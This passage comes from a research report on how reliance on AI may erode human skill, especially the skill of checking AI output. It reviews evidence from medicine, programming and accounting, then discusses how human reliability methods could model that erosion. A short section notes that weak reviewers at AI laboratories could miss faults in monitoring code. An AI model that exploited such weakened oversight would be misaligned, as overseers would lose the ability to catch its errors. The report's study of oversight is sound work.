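The reply lists three other studies of deskilling: the Polish one, a retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues (2025) on the benefits and drawbacks of introducing AI, and a study of trainees. According to the reply, they differ too much in period, patients and method for firm conclusions. The trainee study comes closest to testing never-skilling in colonoscopy.

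Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six Polish doctors, three of whom had trained with detection software and three without. All had to perform at least 500 supervised colonoscopies to qualify. The study covered the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor then did alone and without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss (12.5 against 7.1 percent). They took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, although timings were missing for 38 percent of examinations.

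So training with AI did not stop these doctors from learning to work without it, and it may have taught them to look more carefully. Frequent alerts could show beginners what subtle growths look like, and they can check each alert immediately on the screen. The accountant's trainees would not learn this way from an AI that produces a finished tax return.

The comparison is much weaker than 6,000 patients would suggest, because the training varied by doctor and there were only six doctors. If new endoscopists' detection rates naturally vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, two groups of three would differ by as much as these did about one time in five, even if the training made no difference. Orzeszko and colleagues calculated their confidence interval, 2.9 to 7.6 points, as if each patient had a separate doctor.

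### Telling harmless polyps from dangerous ones

Some software also predicts a polyp's type. *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, followed 30 endoscopists in Montreal for more than four years. The doctors judged 2,855 polyps by eye, and the researchers checked each judgment against the laboratory result. The odds of a correct judgment rose by 3.4 percent a month with AI and by 1.1 percent a month without it, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

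Oleksiw and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI may help doctors to improve. But judgments improved only when doctors had the AI's help, so the improvement could come from better software or from doctors learning when to trust it. Unaided judgments are the relevant measure of the doctors' own skill, and these did not get worse. However, 12 of the 30 doctors never used the AI, and the abstract does not separate their unaided judgments from those of the doctors who did, so the average could hide a loss of skill among the users.

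### Radiology

Radiologists have worked with computer aids for years, but no study seems to have measured how well they read scans unaided before and after months of using AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of this kind in any specialty and found only the Polish one. That search missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may have missed others.

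Radiology does have evidence on how people read while the AI is on. In an experiment described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced readers, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The experimenters had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than real software would have. In a smaller experiment, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cases in which the AI had missed a cancer. They caught a median of 71 percent of the cancers without the AI and 39 percent with it.

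These errors appeared within a single experiment, so they do not require months of exposure. A firm could have a high error probability from the first week of deployment, with no further rise. The endoscopy studies would not reveal this because they test doctors with the AI off.

### A trial that could settle it

None of the studies of practising endoscopists includes a comparison group of doctors who never used AI over the same period. The ACCEPT trial will not provide such a group from the Polish centres, because doctors there use AI on some days and not on others. According to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, trials like ACCEPT will be essential for showing whether better detection reduces cancer, which is a separate question from whether using AI affects doctors' skills.

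A decisive trial would randomly assign doctors, not just patients, to use AI or to go on without it for at least a year. Researchers would measure every doctor's unaided detection rate beforehand, then again during the year on occasional days when both groups worked without AI, with patients assigned to those days at random. They would then compare how the two groups' rates had changed. Changes in patients, workload or season would affect both groups alike. Some doctors in the AI group could use it every day except test days while others alternated, as the Polish doctors did, to show whether regular unaided work protects against a decline. At the end, the researchers would take the AI away and track unaided performance from the first day, to see whether it dips and for how long.

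They should also record withdrawal times and have a second doctor repeat some of the examinations straight away. The repeat examinations would show what the first doctor missed, and the resulting miss rate would be much closer to an error probability than a detection rate is.

The trial would need more doctors than any study so far. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, the researchers would need about 820 unaided patients in each group if every patient's result were independent. But patients of the same doctor share that doctor's skill. With 100 test patients per doctor and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, which corresponds to doctors' rates varying by about 6 points, the required number grows by a factor of

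$$1 + (100 - 1) \times 0.02 \approx 3$$

That makes about 2,450 patients and 25 doctors in each group, or 50 doctors in total. The Polish study had 19 doctors and the Norwegian one had 13. Measuring each doctor beforehand would somewhat reduce the number needed.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order. Such trials need fewer doctors because each one serves as their own comparison. However, the design relies on the effect of the first phase being gone by the time the second begins, and the trial would be run partly to find out whether the effect of AI lingers after doctors stop using it.

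## Do people get worse at checking AI when they stop doing the work themselves?

Researchers tested how well pilots and endoscopists worked without help. The accountant has to work without help only when her system is down. On other days she checks returns the AI has prepared, and forgetting how to prepare one matters on those days only if it also makes her worse at spotting a bad one.

If people get worse at checking AI when they stop doing the work themselves, a firm's risk is higher on every day the AI is running. Otherwise, the loss of skill is a problem only during outages, which the firm can plan for separately, for example by keeping two or three people in practice.

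### Is checking a separate skill?

Suppose the AI has put an overseas payment in the wrong category on a tax return, but the category and amount both look normal. To see the mistake, the accountant has to work out where the payment belongs, as she did when she prepared returns herself, and compare her answer with the AI's. If she can no longer do that reliably, she can only judge whether the AI's answer looks plausible. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a return that leaves out a deduction may contain no wrong entry, and she will notice only if she thinks of the deduction herself. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a scoping review of AI in the workplace, also warns that workers whose skills have narrowed may be less able to detect system errors.

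On the other hand, any careful reader can spot some errors in a tax return, such as a total that doesn't match or another client's name. Reviewing also has its own skills, like knowing where a particular AI tends to go wrong. Someone who reviews hundreds of returns a month gets more practice at these skills than someone who prepares ten, so a full-time reviewer could get better at checking returns while getting worse at preparing them.

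Each argument may be right about a different kind of error. Let $f$ be the share of the AI's serious errors that a careful reader can see on the page. Let $m_{\text{page}}$ be the chance that the accountant misses one of those, and $m_{\text{work}}$ the chance that she misses an error she could find only by working out the answer. Her overall miss rate is

$$m = f\, m_{\text{page}} + (1 - f)\, m_{\text{work}}$$

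Suppose the AI makes 100 serious errors a year, 60 of which are visible on the page. At first the reviewer misses 5 percent of the visible errors and 20 percent of the others, or 11 in all. After a year of only reviewing, she misses 3 percent of the visible errors but half of the others, so about 22 get through.

Now suppose the vendor removes nine-tenths of the visible errors, because those are the easiest to find and fix. The AI makes only 46 serious errors a year, but she still misses about 20 of them, so her miss rate has risen from 22 to 44 percent. As the AI gets better at producing work that looks right, her value as a checker depends more on the skill she no longer practises.

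### Experiments on doing and checking

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested this with 18 people and a display on which a system pursued a moving target. Some people controlled the system and others only monitored it, but all had to detect changes in how it behaved. Those in control did so faster and more accurately. People who had learned by controlling were also better at detecting changes when they later switched to monitoring. Learning by monitoring did not help people detect changes when they later took control.

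These results support the view that the ability to check work depends on doing it, and they suggest that reviewing alone doesn't maintain the skill. But some of the advantage may come from the feel of the controls, which has no equivalent in reviewing a tax return. Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model* describes an earlier experiment with 16 people that set out to separate what people learn through feel from what they learn by eye. The results also don't show how long the advantage lasts after someone stops controlling the system, which the accountant's firm would need to know.

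Translation agencies have a closer equivalent, because a second translator often revises the first one's work. According to *Conceptualising translation revision competence*, two international quality standards seem to imply that any skilled and experienced translator can revise. In *The speck in your brother's eye*, Hansen examined whether good translators are also good revisers, and thought that revising seems to require additional skills, or more competence in certain areas. On that view, revisers need skill at translating, but it isn't enough.

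Checking a machine may also differ from checking a colleague. In *Comparing L2 translation, translation revision, and post-editing competences in translation trainees*, Robert, Schrijver and Ureel had 11 graduate trainees translate, revise a human translation and correct a machine translation. The trainees were better at revising the human translation than at correcting the machine translation. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the result is a reason not to assume that someone who supervises junior accountants well will also supervise an AI well.

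No experiment seems to have tested the accountant's case directly, by having people who used to do a job only review the work for months and then measuring how many planted errors they catch. The newer research on language models mostly measures how well people work alone after using one instead.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Most of these trials measure people within minutes of using the AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and human abilities, reports that the 106 experiments in one meta-analysis of people working with AI took place within laboratory sessions, and that an online experiment measured over-reliance immediately. As with the radiologists' errors, effects that appear this quickly are not evidence that an overseer's error probability will keep rising.

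*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, either with GPT-5 in a sidebar or alone. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The second trial was similar but began with a short pretest, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each session took about 15 minutes. The table shows how people did on the final three questions, without AI.

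| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, since the AI could solve the problems for anyone who couldn't. So more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second trial excluded people based on the pretest instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

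About half of the gap in each trial came from people skipping problems, though in the second trial the difference in skipping could be due to chance. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping. The accountant can't skip a return, but she can approve it without much thought, which is almost as easy. But her name is on the return, so she has more reason to persist than someone earning about three dollars for a set of fraction problems.

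In the second trial, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, against 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain this gap. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 percent, against 77 percent for the people who never had it. Having an AI and not using it can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more motivated or more able to begin with. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

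Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so that working alone feels harder afterwards. They don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

Students show a similar pattern over a somewhat longer period. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17 percent. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version that guided students instead of giving answers largely avoided the harm. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. These people did the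 work and the AI reviewed it, the reverse of the accountant's arrangement.

### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, came closer to testing a reviewer's skills. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

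The quiz tested finding bugs, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library, which Shen and Tamkin consider the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. It didn't test writing code. The programmers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. (The paper gives this as a 17 percent difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percent.) The AI users also weren't significantly faster on the tasks.

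The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to find them. This gap is the best evidence from the language-model trials that doing the work makes people better at judging it. However, the comparison between question types was not preregistered, and a quiz on Trio is not the same as reviewing an AI's code at work.

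Programmers used the assistant in different ways. Four had it write everything, and they averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65 percent. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86 percent. This last approach resembles what a conscientious reviewer does, so the high score would be encouraging if it held up in a larger group. With only two people, it may just mean that both were good programmers.

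### A week later and a month later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it under supervision, with or without AI. The students then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on the immediate test and kept a smaller advantage after a week. The gains faded for students who had the AI write for them, but not for those who used it as a tutor.

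The students' result may differ from the Trio result because of what people did with the time they saved. The students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, whereas Shen and Tamkin had told their programmers to finish as fast as they could. An accountancy firm that buys an AI to get through more returns is in effect also telling its staff to work fast.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month on a task that consists entirely of judging. In each of three sessions, participants decided whether news items (a headline and a picture) were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot that steered them towards the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 percent on average while they were using it, but their accuracy on the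 new items they judged alone was 15.3 percent lower in week 4 than in week 0.

The decline appeared only in the test people took straight after using the AI. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, did not change significantly over the month. This looks more like a temporary effect that grew stronger with repetition than like skill decay, and it resembles the habit that may have affected the Polish endoscopists. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also points out that the study had no group that went without AI for the month. Boredom or harder items in the last session could have contributed to the decline.

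Even a temporary effect could matter for overseers, because someone who reviews AI output all day has nearly always just used AI.

### Months of supervising coding agents

Programmers now spend far longer with AI than anyone in these trials did. In a study of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic put average use of its coding agent, Claude Code, at 20 hours a week, about 80 times the length of one of Liu and colleagues' trials. A coding agent writes code and takes actions such as running commands and editing files. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action, but the user can switch on automatic approval.

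Users approve more automatically as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5 to 9 percent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

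Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people would learn to supervise by supervising. But interruptions are a poor measure of that skill. When Anthropic had Claude classify why people interrupted, only 32 percent did so to correct it or supply missing technical context. Another 17 percent interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because they already had what they needed.

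We can't tell from these data whether experienced users catch more mistakes, because the data don't include how many mistakes the agent made. The experienced users also differ from the beginners in other ways. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or found it unreliable would have stopped long before reaching 750.

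*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how closely they checked the code their AI agents wrote and the actions the agents wanted to take. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This suggests that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily check actions carefully. A command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code wouldn't reveal it.

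Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, though awareness might be expected to make people more careful. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more. Wu and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's habits had changed.

These habits weaken the argument that reviewing AI output keeps people in practice at checking it, because repeatedly clicking "approve" without judging the output gives them little such practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "metacognitive offloading" for the point at which a clinician stops judging independently whether the AI's output is good enough. A firm that counts the hours its staff spend reviewing would include hours when they had stopped making that judgement.

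Developers often describe gains from AI. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Of these, 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9 percent described doing work that had been beyond their reach. Choudhuri's account includes a path on which developers' judgment improves as the AI becomes more skilled. But that account rests on survey answers, and nobody tested the developers' judgment.

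### An accounting firm that lost its software

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a company that for years automated fixed-asset accounting with software older and simpler than today's AI. Fixed-asset accounting means recording long-lived property, such as buildings and machines, and writing down its value over time. When the company stopped using the software during a major reorganisation, the accountants found that they couldn't do the task without it, which caused serious problems for clients, according to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*.

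*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) concludes that growing reliance on the software made both the workers and the organisation complacent. Workers paid less attention to what was going on, to keeping up their own competence, and to assessing the software's output, and their skills eroded as a result. The paper warns that both workers and managers may fail to acknowledge such erosion.

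On this account, the accountants had become worse at both checking and doing the work before anyone switched the software off. This may be because checking the work depends on being able to do it. Complacency may also have damaged both, in which case practising the old task would not by itself make anyone check more carefully.

The case shows that a loss this large can happen in ordinary office work and stay hidden, but not how fast it happens or how common it is. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Some may have forgotten the task, and others may have joined later and never learned it. The firm's accounting manager blamed complacency but still thought the software was highly beneficial (Rinta-Kahila, 2024). He may have been right about the benefit, if the years of saved work were worth more than the disruption at the end. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing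 Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), seems to concern the same company, though it calls it an IT service firm. It describes the deskilling as latent until the system was gone.

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that this could be a general problem. AI assistants might speed up skill decay in experts and slow learning in novices, and people might not notice because their assisted work remains good. The paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no experiment. The Trio trial is some evidence that people do notice, since programmers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than those who had not. But they had watched the AI do their work only minutes earlier. After a few years, the accountant may no longer remember what she used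 to be able to do.

### People who never learned the work

At some AI laboratories, AI now writes most of the new code, and people review it or direct the agents that do. Many of the reviewers learned to program by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, but the next generation may not. If the Trio result carries over to careers, newcomers would be weakest at debugging, the skill they would most need to catch an AI's errors.

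So far, the evidence of never-skilling among programmers comes mostly from self-reports. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed engineers, who said they learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially, when they work with AI. The study suggests that they are instead getting better at designing systems and directing agents. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed junior developers, most of whom thought that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One expected "never" to be as good as someone who grew up without AI. These developers may be underrating themselves, as newcomers often do.

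In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked these users to the rosters of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside their own practice and excluding people who used it instead of practicing. Yao points out that two such programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work and still differ in skill. A laboratory that hires or promotes people based on their AI-assisted code could therefore struggle to tell them apart.

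Experienced programmers are at risk too, because software changes. More than half of the programmers in the Trio trial had at least seven years' experience, and at every level of experience those without AI scored higher on average. When an AI brings an unfamiliar library into a project, even a veteran reviewer is a beginner in that part of the code, and she may remain one if the AI also writes everything that uses the library.

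This loss of skill matters more at an AI laboratory than at most companies, because some of the code trains, tests or monitors the next AI. If a reviewer misses a fault in a monitoring tool, others can miss whatever the tool was supposed to detect. The damage would show only gradually, as experienced engineers leave, and by then the laboratory would need years to train replacements.

Losing the skill to check code by hand may not always matter. Few programmers can read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and hardly anyone thinks software is worse for it. Programmers gave up that skill because compilers follow fixed rules and almost never make mistakes, and because the programming language defines precisely what the result should do. An instruction in English leaves much more open, so an AI can write code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. If engineers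 could specify and test AI-written code as strictly as they do compilers, newcomers might never need to learn to debug it by hand, but until then someone has to be able to read it.

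## How do human reliability methods treat experience, training and elapsed time?

To include the accountant in a risk model, an analyst has to represent her year of reviewing returns without preparing any as a number. Human reliability methods allow for this because experience and training are among the most common performance shaping factors. In the established methods, the analyst rates each factor once and uses the matching multiplier for the whole analysis. Researchers have only recently tried to make the multiplier change with time.

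### Novices and experienced operators

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, came out of Sandia, where the field began. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, sort nuclear plant staff into two levels of skill. A novice has spent less than six months in the job he is licensed or qualified for, and everyone else is experienced. Their standard error probabilities are for experienced people, and the analyst adjusts them for stress and inexperience:

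| Stress | Following steps, experienced | Following steps, novice | Dynamic task, experienced | Dynamic task, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | × 2 | × 2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Optimum | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Moderately high | × 2 | × 4 | × 5 | × 10 |
| Extremely high | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In a dynamic task, the operator has to respond to what the plant is doing and make decisions. The last row replaces the error probability with a fixed value, for which Swain and Guttmann give a range of 0.03 to 0.75. These values come from the October 1980 draft. Minogue, in *Research Information Letter No. 140*, dates the final edition to August 1983, and a working analyst would use that edition.

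Swain and Guttmann's method at most doubles the error probability for inexperience, a figure they say rests on their judgment. They reasoned that three years of training before licensing gives operators enough knowledge, but that operators need about six months of unsupervised work to become confident in their own decisions. They based the six months on similar industrial jobs and the opinions of senior operators. They also suspected that doubling was too little for new maintenance workers, whose training was less complete, but had no data to support a higher figure.

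Under this rule, the accountant would be a novice reviewer for six months. Her assumed error probability on tasks that need judgment would then halve and stay constant, so the rule cannot represent an experienced person getting worse. Swain and Guttmann also assume that a plant does not keep anyone whose skills are less than acceptable.

### A forgetting curve with no scale

Swain and Guttmann knew that skill fades. Operators practised emergencies in a simulator during their original training, and Swain and Guttmann complained that the industry then seemed to assume the lessons would "remain with them forever". Operators had to requalify every two years, but the rules were loose enough that many probably did so without practising emergencies in a simulator. Airline pilots had to do it every six months.

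They drew a graph of how well operators cope with emergencies after formal training ends. One line falls for operators who never practise again, and the other rises for those who have periodic practice sessions. The vertical axis runs from "low" to "high", the horizontal axis shows only "time", and the caption calls the relationship hypothetical. They wrote that researchers would have to find the right practice intervals by experiment. An analyst therefore can't read a multiplier off the graph for an operator who last practised eight months ago.

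Elsewhere in the handbook, Swain and Guttmann estimate that frequent practice would cut error probabilities in emergencies by a factor of 2 to 10. By frequent practice they mean periodic recertification in a simulator and, at least once a month, talking through what to do in each of the major potential problems. They favoured talking through because, in an informal test for an earlier reactor safety study, operators could explain in general terms what they would do but were not always sure where the switches were.

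The 0.25 error probability for extreme stress also reflects a lack of practice. Swain and Guttmann started from two military studies of emergencies, which found error probabilities of 0.15 for well-drilled Air Force personnel and 0.33 for raw Army recruits. They placed plant operators in between because these operators knew their plant well but had little practice with emergencies. An analyst would use the same 0.25 for an operator who trained in the simulator last week and one who last trained there two years ago. If a plant keeps its crews highly practised, the handbook allows analysts to reduce the error probabilities after a large loss of reactor coolant, in some cases by a factor of ten or more.

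Swain and Guttmann let the error probability change within a single accident. After a large loss of coolant, they expected operators to be too incredulous to do anything useful for the first minute. The error probability would then fall to 0.9 after five minutes, 0.1 after half an hour and 0.01 after several hours, as long as the automatic safety systems worked. They admitted that the curve was speculative, because no such accident had ever happened. They also proposed that under time pressure the error probability doubles after each failed attempt to correct a problem, so a person who starts at 0.2 reaches 0.8 after two failures and is certain to fail after three.

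THERP also tabulates a decline over days, in which a person who inspects the same area daily becomes less likely each day to recognise something out of place. This is perhaps the closest THERP comes to the accountant's situation, though the inspector has walked past the item before, while the accountant sees a new return each time.

### The factor of 17 for unfamiliar tasks

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1985 and is not specific to nuclear power. The analyst places the task in one of nine general types, each with a basic error probability, and then adjusts that probability for up to 38 conditions that make errors more likely. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives a multiplier of about 17 for being unfamiliar with a task, among the largest in the method. The multiplier is about 11 for shortage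 of time and about 1.4 for boredom.

These multipliers are maximums. The analyst judges what proportion of the condition applies when the person does the task, and scales the multiplier to match. He and Söffker (2023), in *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model*, give the formula as

$$m = 1 + (M - 1)\,p$$

where $M$ is the maximum multiplier and $p$ is the proportion, from 0 to 1. If an analyst decides that the accountant is a quarter of the way to being wholly unfamiliar with overseas payments, her multiplier is 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5. Another analyst might choose a tenth, for a multiplier of 2.6, or a half, for a multiplier of 9. Nothing in the formula ties $p$ to the months since she last prepared a return, so the analyst has to guess what a year without practice is worth.

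Bell and Williams checked the multipliers against about 25,000 papers and other sources. They kept only experiments with error counts, at least ten people in each condition, and participants who resembled working adults. That left 180 papers, from which they concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions were fit for purpose. A condition passed if new evidence supported it or if there was no new evidence against it, so the result is weaker support for the multipliers than it may seem.

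HEART has some multipliers that depend on time. People are about 2.4 times as likely to err at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon. Each 24 hours of lost sleep multiplies errors by 1.2, and the effect compounds. In tasks that involve detecting, recalling or recognising, errors rise by 16 percent for every ten years of age between 25 and 85. An analyst could therefore work out how much ten years of ageing would affect the accountant's reviewing. Ten years without preparing a return would probably matter much more, but time since last practice is not among the conditions that Bell and Williams revised or added.

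### SPAR-H and IDHEAS

SPAR-H is a simpler method that analysts use for US nuclear plants. It starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight factors, and each rating has a fixed multiplier: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and work processes. For example, high stress doubles the error probability and extreme stress multiplies it by five. The analyst rates experience and training once for the task, and the value stays fixed.

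SPAR-H also has a way to keep the result below 1. If $P_0$ is the starting probability and $S$ is the product of all eight multipliers,

$$P = \frac{P_0\,S}{P_0\,(S - 1) + 1}$$

In the earlier example, a starting probability of 0.2 with two multipliers of 3 then gives 0.69 instead of an impossible 1.8, because the formula multiplies the odds of failure rather than the probability.

Analysts have found the ratings hard to apply. Laumann and Rasmussen interviewed consultants who had used SPAR-H in the petroleum industry and read the consultants' reports. Their paper, *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, suggests new definitions and multipliers for several of the factors, including experience and training.

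Most human reliability methods rely on expert judgment to estimate how much each factor matters, according to Park, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Approach to the Relationship between Performance Shaping Factors*. They looked for direct evidence in a simulator of a new Korean reactor type. Two three-person crews were licensed for that type, and two crews were licensed for others. Experience, meaning a licence for this reactor type, affected how long each instruction took, how soon crews started cooling the reactor, and how many errors they made. Four crews are too few to estimate the size of the effect well. The operators averaged 13 years of plant experience, and the experiment did not test whether recent practice mattered.

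The NRC developed a newer family of methods, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), partly because its older ones were based on too little data. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write in their draft report, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data*, that the resulting uncertainties were sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. They collected error data from nuclear simulators and operations, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment, and sorted them into 27 tables.

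In IDHEAS, the base error probability depends on how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Training and experience is one of 17 other factors that weight this base up or down. This distinction could be useful in the accountant's case. An overseas payment of a kind she has never handled is an unfamiliar scenario, which affects the base, while her lack of recent practice seems to belong under training and experience, which affects the weighting.

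IDHEAS also treats running out of time separately from other failures, which suits an overseer who has to catch up before she can act. Xing and colleagues plan to expand the tables as data arrive, but even with better tables, the analyst would have to rate an overseer again to track how she changes from month to month.

### Letting the factor move

Researchers in dynamic human reliability analysis simulate a person working through an event and calculate the error probability at each moment. They need a computer to set the performance shaping factors as the simulation runs, because an analyst can't stop it every few seconds to enter a new rating. The number of factors makes this difficult. *Dynamicizing SPAR-H* (Boring, Mortenson and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Idaho National Laboratory on a version that needs only the eight factors in SPAR-H.

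Earlier work had shown that a computer can derive some of the eight factors from the state of the plant. For example, a task is complex if many readings are changing at once. Stress and fitness for duty depend on the person, so the simulation also needs a model of the operator. Boring and colleagues provide data for calculating experience and training automatically, and point out that this factor affects how long a task takes as well as how often people get it wrong. An out-of-practice overseer would then be more likely to misjudge a payment, and more likely to still be working on it when it clears.

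*A mathematical approach to using the forgetting curve* (2025), also from Idaho, makes the factor depend on how many times a person has trained and how long ago the last training was. Its developers fitted the model to experimental data on training and performance. Two operators who both last trained six months ago can therefore get different values if one has trained twice and the other ten times. This fits the experiments in which people who kept practising after first mastering a task forgot less.

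HEART's formula can turn a forgetting curve into a multiplier if we assume, for illustration, that the proportion of unfamiliarity $p$ equals the share of skill a person has lost, $1 - R$. If the accountant keeps 80 percent of her skill after one month, as in the earlier comparison of the two curves, her multiplier is 1 + 16 × 0.2 = 4.2. After a year, she keeps 44 percent under the power law, for a multiplier of about 10, and 7 percent under the exponential curve, for a multiplier of about 16. A refresher would bring the multiplier back close to 1.

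The example shows how much the result depends on the shape of the curve, but the link between lost skill and extra errors is just as uncertain. Someone who has become 20 percent slower may still get every answer right if she has enough time. Tatel's meta-analysis also suggests that time without practice is a poor guide on its own to how much skill remains. Automatic calculation would remove the analyst's subjectivity and make results repeatable, as Boring and colleagues expect, but if the curve is wrong, every analyst will get the same wrong number.

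For overseers, someone would also have to decide what counts as training. A nuclear operator's simulator sessions are easy to count because they have dates, but the accountant handles tax returns every day without preparing any. Her factor never rises if each return she reviews counts as practice, but starts rising in her first week as a reviewer if none does. The evidence on whether reviewing maintains the skill of doing is too thin to show which is closer to the truth, and a forgetting-curve model can't settle it because it takes the answer as an input.

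### Effects that arrive late or stay on

A condition's effect on a person may change more slowly than the condition itself. In *Identification of Performance Shaping Factor Lag and Linger Effects*, Park, Kim and Boring (2019) say that an effect lags if it takes time to build up after the condition begins, and lingers if it carries over to the next task after the condition has ended. An ordinary analysis applies the condition's multiplier at the start of a task and removes it at the end.

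They modelled stress using research on stress hormones. In their model, the stress multiplier rises quickly, then more slowly, and peaks after 60 minutes. Once the task ends, it falls exponentially and is back to normal after 180 minutes. If another stressful task begins before then, the remaining stress is multiplied by the new stress, up to SPAR-H's maximum of 5.

Park and colleagues then applied the model to recordings of licensed crews in a reactor simulator. In one scenario, the crew had to find which steam generator had a ruptured tube. A static analysis gave a stress multiplier of 5 throughout that step, while the model with lag put it between 1 and about 2.5. The crew made no error during that step. The errors came when the model with lag and linger gave a higher value than the static analysis, sometimes after the crew had finished the important actions.

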